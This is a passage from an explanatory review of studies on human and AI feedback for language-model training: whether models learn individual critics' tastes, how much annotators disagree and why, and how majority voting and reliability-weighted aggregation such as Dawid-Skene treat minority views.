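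For the last column, the researchers trained on data from everyone except five less prolific workers, tested on those five, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this with five different groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell every time. The largest drop comes from a group that wrote only about 44 questions, so a single question changes its accuracy by more than two points, but a drop in all five groups is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

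The unseen workers may simply have written harder questions. To check a similar worry about the busiest workers, Geva and colleagues held out all of one worker's examples, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training data in place of an equal number of other examples. If difficulty were the only problem, training on a few of that worker's questions shouldn't have helped much. On both question sets, accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, but on MNLI it barely changed.

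Some of this rise may come from subject matter, since a worker who writes one question about magnets may well write another. Even so, the model's accuracy depended on having trained on other examples by the same writer. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI avoided this effect because it is far larger and spreads its examples more evenly. They recommend having different people write the training and test examples.

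This evidence about feedback is only indirect, because the workers wrote questions for a model to answer, whereas critics influence how a model writes. But a few hundred critiques by a handful of critics resemble OpenBookQA more than MNLI.

### From two critics to thirty-one

For critiques, the closest thing to a comparison between critics comes from two studies by the same research group. In 2022, two of the researchers wrote all 100 critiques for Scheurer and colleagues. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators, who could choose how many tasks to take on and wrote 5,000 critiques between them. Both studies fine-tuned GPT-3 on refinements and measured how often evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones:

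| Model | 2022, 100 critiques | 2023, 100 critiques | 2023, 5,000 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model that wrote the drafts | 35.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those drafts | 44.0% | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements of the drafts | 51.0% | 19.6% | 31.3% |

In 2022, the model scored 16 points above the instruction-tuned baseline with 100 critiques. Nine of those points also appear in the middle row, which involves no critiques. That leaves seven for the critiques, and each figure has a standard error of about five points.

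One of the researchers did the judging in that experiment, and it isn't clear from the paper whether this was one of the two critics. If it was, the 51% is like Dan's opinion of the model trained on his own feedback. In a separate, better-designed evaluation, two members of the team who had written no critiques preferred the refinements to the original drafts 67% of the time. So people other than the critics also thought the critiques improved the summaries, though close colleagues may well have similar ideas about summaries. This evaluation can't show what the fine-tuned model learned, because it covered only the refinements, which a model wrote after being given the critique.

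In a 2023 experiment, a model trained with 100 critiques did no better than one trained on uncriticised drafts, and both did worse than the instruction-tuned baseline. With 5,000 critiques, the model beat the version trained on drafts by four points and also beat GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries, which scored 28.9%.

It is tempting to conclude that a model can learn two people's habits from 100 critiques but needs thousands to find what 31 people have in common. Scheurer and colleagues lean this way themselves, and say that the more varied feedback, which they also blame for the failure of their embedding selector, may explain much of the difference. This is a conjecture, because they never varied the number of critics while keeping everything else fixed. Their appendix lists seven differences between the studies:

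- In 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques and judged the results, while in 2023 hired annotators did both.
- The 2022 instructions told critics to say how to improve the summary. The 2023 critics could write what they liked about its main shortcoming.
- The method for selecting refinements changed.
- The human-written summaries were much better in 2023.
- The test set grew from 100 posts to 698.
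- The settings for sampling and fine-tuning changed.
- The prompts changed.

The better human summaries explain why every model's score fell in 2023, but not why the fine-tuned model dropped below the baseline, since both were compared with the same summaries. The training settings might explain that drop. The model went through its 100 examples four times in 2022 but only once in 2023, at the same learning-rate setting. A model that sees so few examples only once may not learn much from them, whoever wrote the critiques.

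The change in instructions also makes "more varied feedback" ambiguous. Two critics who must always say what to add will write uniform critiques even if their tastes differ, and 31 critics under the same rule might have too.

The 2023 study gives some indication of how much of a typical critique is personal. Evaluators checked whether new versions of a summary addressed the critic's most important point. They did so 57.4% of the time when a model revised the summary after reading the critique and a second step picked the best of five attempts, and 30.8% of the time when the model revised it without reading the critique. A fault that a model corrects without being told about it is unlikely to be one critic's private concern. The annotators' own ideal summaries addressed the point 74% of the time, but the same person wrote both the ideal summary and the critique, so this figure is weak evidence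 that anyone else would have agreed with the point.

Neither study cleanly tested the fine-tuned model with held-out critics. In the 2023 study, the researchers qualified the same 31 annotators for every task, so some who ranked the final summaries had probably also written critiques. This matters less with 31 people than with two, because most rankings would come from someone other than the critic whose habit was in question.

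### Comparisons from a different pool

The 2023 study also tested whether a reward model trained on one pool of annotators can predict another. The researchers trained one reward model on 5,000 comparisons from their own annotators and another, of the same size, on 90,000 comparisons from a summarisation dataset published in 2020. They then measured how often each model predicted which summary an annotator had preferred:

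| Training data | Accuracy on the 2023 pool | Accuracy on the 2020 pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comparisons from the 2023 pool | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| 90,000 comparisons from the 2020 pool | 68.6% | 69.3% |

Each model did better than the other on the annotators it was trained on. On the 2023 pool, the model trained on 5,000 comparisons from that pool beat the one trained on 18 times as many from elsewhere. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that preferences can vary considerably between datasets, which strongly affects what a reward model learns.

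The 2023 annotators compared summaries by a model that didn't exist in 2020, so the two datasets differ in what people judged as well as in who judged it. A reward model might fail on the other dataset because its summaries differ from those the model was trained on, even if both pools of annotators had identical tastes. The 73.4% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used those same test posts to decide when to stop training the local model. On a separate set of 200 posts, the two models scored almost the same, 69.5% and 69.0%.

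The local model lost 11.5 points when tested on the other pool, while the model trained on 90,000 comparisons lost less than one. If the pools simply wanted different things, one might expect both models to do noticeably worse. Perhaps the model with more data learned more of what the two pools have in common, or perhaps the 2023 annotators were easier to predict.

The local model's 73.4% accuracy is slightly higher than the 70% rate at which pairs of annotators agreed, but a model can exceed that rate without learning individual tastes. If each annotator independently sides with a common view 82% of the time, two of them agree 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time, and a model that had learned only the common view would predict each annotator's choices with 82% accuracy.

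### Checking against an answer key

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the held-out critic. Tone and length don't affect the score, so a higher score means the model learned something besides its critic's taste.

By this measure, models can learn a good deal about quality from a single critic. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from one much larger model, Qwen3-235B. On Knights and Knaves, a type of puzzle about who is lying, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 80.2% with self-distillation and to 88.0% with feedback modelling, in which the model also learns to predict the critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques reached 37.3%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the two methods had a smaller advantage, reaching 54.8% and 56.7% against 52.6% without critiques.

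Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that gave only the verdict, correct or incorrect. The model had therefore been using what the critic said about its mistakes, as well as the verdict.

Checking answers against a key can't show whether the model also picked up the critic's taste. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence with their feedback-conditional policy, which learns to write answers that would draw a given critique. In one experiment, they compared training on casual, vague "user" critiques, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result," with training on precise "reviewer" critiques that covered several aspects of the answer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% before training to 32.8% with user-style critiques and 35.3% with reviewer-style ones.

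The model thus learned most of what it could from either style. But GPT-5-nano wrote both critiques of each answer in a single response. Because both styles came from the same critic, the experiment can't show what happens when critics disagree. The researchers also compared the styles only on accuracy, so it is unknown whether casual critiques led to more casual answers.

The experiment on superfluous code, mentioned in the last section, did look at style. The researchers tried several requested critiques and measured accuracy as well:

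| Requested critique | Accuracy | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain praise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct, but too wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, but with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

An ordinary instruction-tuned model with the same critiques in its prompt never included code, and its accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%. The sensitivity therefore came from training on critiques.

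In the third row, the requested critique describes the answer as correct, yet accuracy was almost 15 points lower than under plain praise. The model followed the remark about style more closely than the remark about correctness. A likely reason is that code and mistakes often occurred together in its training data, since code was also common in the answers it wrote to earn a scathing review. So in learning what this critic disliked, the model didn't separate style from quality.

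Taste and quality can also conflict. The praise for concision described in the last section kept shortening the model's answers and also made training less stable. Without it, the answers grew steadily longer, which Luo and colleagues think is healthier because difficult mathematics tends to need more working.

In their experiments, GPT-5-nano gave each answer a numerical score and a critique. They trained one model on the scores with standard reinforcement learning and another on the critiques as a feedback-conditional policy. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, 38.4% and 38.7%, but GPT-5-nano gave higher scores to the one trained on its scores. The higher scores may reflect clearer explanations, which an answer key would miss, or only GPT-5-nano's taste.

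### When the only critic is a model

Both of these studies rely on a single AI critic, which makes the tests at the start of this section harder to apply. Telling the model who wrote each critique, or training a classifier to find out, is pointless when every critique has the same author. Any habit of the critic's appears throughout the dataset, and collecting more of its critiques only repeats it. Only the held-out-critic test can still be used, and it requires a judge with different habits.

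Creative writing shows why the choice of judge matters. Song and colleagues trained their model to write stories and tested it on two benchmarks that use a language model to score writing from 1 to 10. LitBench tests stories, the kind of writing the model was trained on. WritingBench tests many kinds of writing, and its judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which had not been the critic. The untrained model scored 4.20 on LitBench and 5.71 on WritingBench. The table gives the change from those scores.

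| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt, no critiques | +2.63 | +0.21 |
| Reinforcement learning with a second attempt after a critique | +2.21 | +0.58 |
| Feedback Descent, which improves text without changing the weights | +4.05 | −0.41 |
| Self-distillation | +4.60 | +1.00 |
| Feedback modelling | +4.20 | +0.68 |

Every method gained far more on LitBench than on WritingBench. Self-distillation more than doubled the score on LitBench but added only one point on WritingBench. Feedback Descent did nearly as well on LitBench but scored lower than the untrained model on WritingBench.

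This pattern would appear if the models had learned to please a particular judge, but also if they had learned to write stories and were then tested on other kinds of writing. The two benchmarks differ in both judge and type of writing, so the results can't separate the explanations. The paper's discussion of results doesn't name the model that scored LitBench. If it was the critic, self-distillation's 8.80 mainly shows that the critic liked work that followed its own advice. The one-point gain on WritingBench is better evidence of quality because it came from a different judge and less familiar tasks.

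Even a different model may share the critic's tastes if both learned from similar text, so having human readers score the same stories would be a stronger test.

AI critics may also be easier to imitate than people. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model to write the annotator's critique and then the refinement. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a model trained on refinements alone. These figures come from a separate evaluation and aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Song and colleagues found instead that predicting critiques helped. The two studies used very different models and tasks, but one critic that follows a fixed format is surely more predictable than 31 people writing as they please. If so, a model trained on a single AI critic can learn more easily from the critiques, but it can also pick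 up the critic's habits more easily.

### Biases that strangers share

A held-out-critic test has a blind spot for anything that the strangers and the critics both get wrong. A confident tone is the best-documented example. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer in different tones. Some answers were to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out cases where the model refused to answer, they found factual errors in the following shares of answers:

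| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in exactly the wrong order, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so either many of them didn't, or a confident tone persuaded them there was no need. The cautious answers were more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their error counts aren't strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias could explain a 22-point difference on the assertive answers.

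Assertive answers also received higher marks for overall quality. The correlation was 0.68, with different groups of people rating quality and assertiveness. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because a good answer gives its author more reason to be confident. But training on such ratings rewards a model for sounding more confident whether or not it is right.

There is less evidence that this happens in training. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call the finding preliminary, and those models differed from Llama 2 in many other ways.

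A held-out-critic test with other editors from the same paper would therefore probably count the invented opinion about the bridge as an improvement.

Instructions can shift what people pay attention to, at least slightly. Some of the crowdworkers had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, and their scores reflected those errors more closely than did the scores of workers without a checklist. This suggests that part of a shared bias comes from what people overlook rather than what they want.

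### The missing experiment

None of the critique studies in this section trained separate models on different critics and then had each critic judge all of the models. That would be the most direct way to find out how much a model learns its critic's idiosyncrasies.

Two editors, Anna and Dan, could each critique the same 1,000 draft summaries under the same instructions. Researchers would then train one model on Anna's critiques and another on Dan's, with identical settings, and show both editors pairs of new summaries without saying which model wrote which. If the models had learned only quality, Anna and Dan should broadly agree about which is better. Suppose instead that Dan prefers his model's summaries 70% of the time, while Anna prefers them only 35% of the time. Carelessness could pull both figures towards 50% but couldn't put them on opposite sides of it, so the models must have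 learned something that Anna and Dan disagree about.

Strangers would then compare both models with the untrained one to see whether either had improved for anyone else. A fact-checker would look for errors that all the judges had missed. The researchers would also need several pairs of critics, since Anna and Dan might be unusually alike or different.

A variation would test the 2023 conjecture about varied feedback by training one model on 100 critiques by one person and another on 100 critiques by 31 people, with the same instructions and number of passes through the data. If strangers judged that the single critic's model improved faster, uniform feedback would be easier to learn from. If only that critic thought so, the model would mainly have been learning the critic's idiosyncrasies.

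The annotators in 2023 needed about three minutes per critique, so one person could write 1,000 critiques in only around 50 hours. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on collecting their data and evaluating the results. That amount would probably pay for several pairs of critics.

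## How much do feedback givers disagree, and why?

When two people compare the same two answers, their rate of agreement is often only about 70%, so it can matter whose critiques a model learns from. Some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, but some arises because the same person can judge the same pair differently on a second try.

### Correcting for luck

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same verdict. In the 2023 summarisation study, 17 annotators compared summaries of the same ten Reddit posts. They agreed with one another 70% of the time and with the researchers 81% of the time. The gap makes sense if the researchers' verdicts were close to a common view. By the calculation in the last section, people who each side with such a view 82% of the time agree with one another only 70% of the time. But the researchers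 had chosen the annotators partly for agreeing with them, and ten posts is a very small sample.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a pool of 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. They agreed 71.4% of the time. With two options chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so

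κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

On the same assumption, the Reddit annotators' 70% becomes 0.40. The experts agreed most on law and regulation (0.503) and least on the arts (0.348), much as the contrast between proofs and poems would suggest.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same verdict. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but since the first annotator accepted everything, chance agreement was also 99.5% and kappa was 0.

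Experts also disagree with each other. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. The experts could call a tie, so they had more ways to differ than if they had been required to pick one answer.

Language models agree with each other more than people do. On 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time and language models more than 90%. The models may be more reliable judges, or they may share more biases.

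### Who judged what

Researchers can't separate one person's habits from another's unless they know who gave each judgement. In their 2023 review, Kirk and colleagues called for an anonymous identifier on every item of feedback because they worried that so few people had so much influence. In one prominent dataset, 20 people had supplied 80% of the feedback. Some datasets have since improved. HelpSteer2, a set of helpfulness ratings, originally contained only average scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that an update includes the individual annotations.

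The best-known dataset of this kind comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then talked with 21 models on topics of their choice, many controversial, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

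Nearly all participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

An agreement rate can't be calculated from PRISM, because only one person rated each conversation. But it does include clusters of people who happened to ask the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that differences in preference persisted within such clusters. No model pleased a majority, either. Even the model Americans chose most often would win only 45% of the time against three random rivals, compared with 25% by chance.

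PRISM's participants come from many countries, but they all speak English and are disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), a more recent multi-country dataset, excludes PRISM from its comparisons because of PRISM's Western skew and lack of diversity in values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 identifiable annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

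They also found that measured agreement depends on which answers people see. Someone who tells a chatbot about a loss might want religious comfort or secular advice. If all four answers are secular, a religious reader and a secular reader may pick the same one, and the data will show agreement. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Conventional datasets therefore probably understate how much people's values differ.

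Written critiques of the same answer seem to overlap less than votes do. Fewer than one point in ten passed the RLBFF filter described earlier, which required every annotator of an answer to raise a similar point. The annotators may not have disagreed about most of the discarded points, because critics can notice different things and still agree with each other's comments when they read them.

### Why people disagree

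*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagreed. They selected pairs of answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where annotators had opposite preferences and at least one felt strongly. This was 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples and recorded what seemed to have divided the annotators. The table shows the main causes, and a single case could have several.

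| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Taste in length | 38% | 44% | Advice on gold or silver necklaces in 356 words or 53 |
| Taste in format | 20% | 32% | A comparison of two hot pots as a list or under headings |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
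| Views on safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to explain how to discipline a pet physically |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% | A doubtful algorithm for a problem in number theory |

When an answer contains a mistake, annotators probably disagree partly because some of them fail to notice the error. Others may have noticed it and thought it minor. Ambiguity in the user's request or in the annotators' instructions can also cause disagreement, but clearer instructions have only a limited effect. Kirk and colleagues found several projects in which agreement stayed low despite detailed guidelines.

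Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their method can't establish this, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. If one annotator picked the short answer and another the long one, they may well have disagreed about length. But the first annotator might have picked the long answer a week later, which would mean the original choice didn't reflect a lasting preference.

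Values raise a similar problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers, including two from opposite ends of a scale such as traditional versus secular values. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly to each side. Each person saw only about seven prompts per scale, so even someone choosing at random would often average some way from the middle. The survey is good evidence that people in the same country differ, but the spread exaggerates how much.

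### When several answers will do

Two annotators may also disagree because both answers are fine and they have to give a judgment anyway. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had chosen an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

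These figures leave out a sixth annotator, whom the researchers dropped for agreeing less with the others (0.49, against 0.56 among the rest). Dropping such annotators is common practice, but it raises measured agreement and would also exclude someone whose taste is unusual but stable.

Jha found a similar pattern when comparing experts with crowdworkers. On 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups' verdicts differed in 23.6% of cases. They picked opposite winners in only 9.2% of all cases, so in about three-fifths of the differences, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

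Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, dropped the forced choice. They turned topics from Malaysian online discussions into prompts and had three language models answer each one. Twenty Malaysian participants then labelled each answer they were shown as acceptable or unacceptable and gave a short reason. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and they could accept any number of answers, including all or none.

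In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one answer. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the second answer.

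The 79% is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose they had accepted answers at random at that rate. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given answer would be

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

and the chance that at least two of the three answers to a prompt pass this test would be

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81

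The headline share of prompts with several accepted answers could have come from people with no common standard. Requiring all three participants to approve an answer lowers that share to 21.5%, but chance alone would give about 18%. There is firmer evidence that people often accept more than one answer when they are free to. Their written reasons suggest that they thought about their choices. The researchers don't present the 20 participants as representative of Malaysia.

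### Asking the same person twice

Most of the figures so far mix idiosyncrasies, which persist, with momentary noise, and one judgement per item can't separate the two.

Suppose Ben and Anna repeatedly choose between a short summary and an equally good long one. Ben picks the short one 90% of the time and Anna 50% of the time, so they agree 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. Two people tossing coins would also agree 50% of the time, so you can't tell from Ben and Anna's agreement rate that Ben prefers short summaries.

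A second round of judging does. Ben would agree with his earlier self 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time and Anna with hers 50% of the time, for an average of 66%. That is 16 points more than they agree with each other, whereas coin-tossers would agree with themselves no more than with anyone else. In general, if p and q are the probabilities that two people pick the first of two answers, and their repeat judgements are independent of their earlier ones,

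average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

Here that is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. The second round has to come after people have forgotten their first verdicts, or they will look more consistent than they are.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time (73.9% when their first preference was strong, 58.6% when it was slight). This is no higher than the roughly 70% agreement between different people in the studies above. The comparison is loose, because these participants were judging how a model used its memory of them, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, people who disagree 30% of the time don't necessarily have different tastes.

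People repeat some judgements much more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But different people agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. They seem to have had fairly stable but different ideas of when two answers mean the same thing.

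Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for people who had contradicted themselves. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same participant had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs (19.9%). In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

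They then looked at 44 cases in PRISM where a participant had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no opinion. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In 14 cases, the participant seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One gave a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

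The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among annotations in general. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, because PRISM participants saw up to four opening replies side by side. A plain greeting could have scored well next to poor replies and badly next to a livelier one.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on an unstable preference can be defensible, since someone who picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators in advance and have to repeat some questions to find them.

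### Groups and individuals

Repeating questions is expensive. If people's backgrounds predicted their judgements, a developer could ask annotators for their age and nationality instead. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether backgrounds predict judgements, using five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the person's ID number.

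For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the person's ID improved them far more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The small gain in the first group came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, for whom the demographic description worked as an ID.

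Some of the ID's advantage may have little to do with taste. All five datasets consist of ratings, so the model can also use an ID to learn who scores everything high, a habit that doesn't affect comparisons.

Other studies do find group differences. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work in which annotators' backgrounds affected their judgements, especially when the content concerned their own group, as with LGBTQ annotators and homophobic posts. In PRISM, one model ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone in the US sample. All-male panels tended to choose models that served everyone else less well.

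These results are compatible, because groups can differ even when group membership is a poor predictor of any one member's preference. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer short answers. A majority vote would favor short answers in the first group and long answers in the second, but a developer who knew only someone's group would guess that person's preference correctly 60% of the time. If people choose according to their own preference 90% of the time, a developer who knew a person's preference would predict their choice correctly 90% of the time.

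A description of someone's values may be a better guide to their ratings than their demographic group. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to write such descriptions from people's past ratings. The descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings and contained more useful information than demographics did. However, a developer needs a set of ratings from each person to produce these descriptions.

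## What does pooling everyone's feedback keep, and what does it lose?

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to train one model on everyone's feedback, with no record of who gave what. This works well if people's differences are mostly errors, but less well if they want different things, because one set of answers then has to serve them all.

### Safety in numbers

Suppose k critics each score the same summary out of ten, and their idiosyncrasies are independent with variance σ². The idiosyncratic part of the average score then has variance

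σ² / k

If a typical critic's taste moves a score by one point, the average of 25 critics is typically off by only a fifth of a point. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that the critics share. If every critic adds half a point for a confident ending, the average rises by half a point too, and adding 2,500 more critics like them wouldn't change that.

More feedback from the same people reduces momentary noise but not the effect of their tastes. Ten thousand comments by Dan describe Dan very precisely. What matters is how many people contribute and how evenly. If critic a supplies a share w_a of the data,

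effective number of critics = 1 / Σ_a w_a²

The effective number of critics is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the data. With equal shares, it equals the actual number of critics. If one of 31 critics writes 40% of the data and the other 30 write 2% each, the sum is 0.4² + 30 × 0.02² = 0.172, so the pool is equivalent to about 5.8 equally active critics. Spreading the remaining 60% over more people could never raise this above 1/0.4² = 6.25. In the dataset where 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, the effective number can't exceed about 31, however many others took part.

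A developer can give the busiest critic's comments less weight, but then less momentary noise averages out. Even the effective number of critics overstates how much independent information they provide if their tastes are related. If any two critics' tastes have a correlation of 0.2, the equally weighted average of k critics has variance σ²(0.2 + 0.8/k), so even an unlimited number of such critics is equivalent to only five independent ones.

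### Votes weighted by reliability

When annotators give labels instead of scores, a developer can take a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). If a shared bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right even less often, about 35% of the time.

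Picking a single winner can also magnify small differences. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted the answers labelled A 212 times, B 220 times and C 193 times. Keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt gave A 57 wins, B 36 and C 14. Tie-breaking may explain part of A's lead, since two answers often get the same number of votes when only three people judge them.

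The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979, gives more weight to reliable annotators. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, a 2021 paper, sets out the procedure, which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of the annotators' reliability to find the most probable true label for each item.
2. Use those labels to re-estimate how reliable each annotator is.

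In the simplest version, each annotator has one probability p of being right. With two equally common labels, an annotator's vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who guesses at random gets 0. If an annotator is right less than 50% of the time, the weight is negative, so a vote for one label counts as evidence for the other.

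This is sensible if every item has a true label and some annotators are careless, but it misjudges a consistent minority. Suppose five editors, including Ben, compare 100 pairs of summaries. In 40 pairs, one summary is more accurate and all five choose it. The other 60 pairs differ only in length, and Ben always picks the shorter summary while the others pick the longer one. Starting from the majority verdicts, the model estimates that Ben is right 40% of the time and gives him a weight of −0.4. Although Ben is perfectly consistent, he gets a lower weight than someone who tosses a coin, and his votes for the more accurate summaries now count slightly against them.

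A careful annotator can suffer in the same way. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that a highly reliable annotator will look dubious if most of the others are very unreliable. This could happen to Anna if she is the only editor who checks dates.

A fuller version of the model estimates how often each annotator confuses each label with each other label. This takes L(L − 1) numbers per annotator for L labels, and according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the model often overfits small datasets. With enough data, it can use the labels of an annotator who labels anything offensive as "hateful", because it learns how that person's labels correspond to the other annotators' labels. But it still treats the others' idea of hatefulness as the truth.

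### When the votes split

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what models learn from divided votes, using HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they split between hate speech and offensive, and none chose normal. If disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, that share would be at most a third.

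The researchers trained BERT in three ways. One model learned the majority labels and another learned the vote shares, such as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive. The third model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

| Measure | Majority labels | Vote shares | Averaged annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
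| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about hate speech versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

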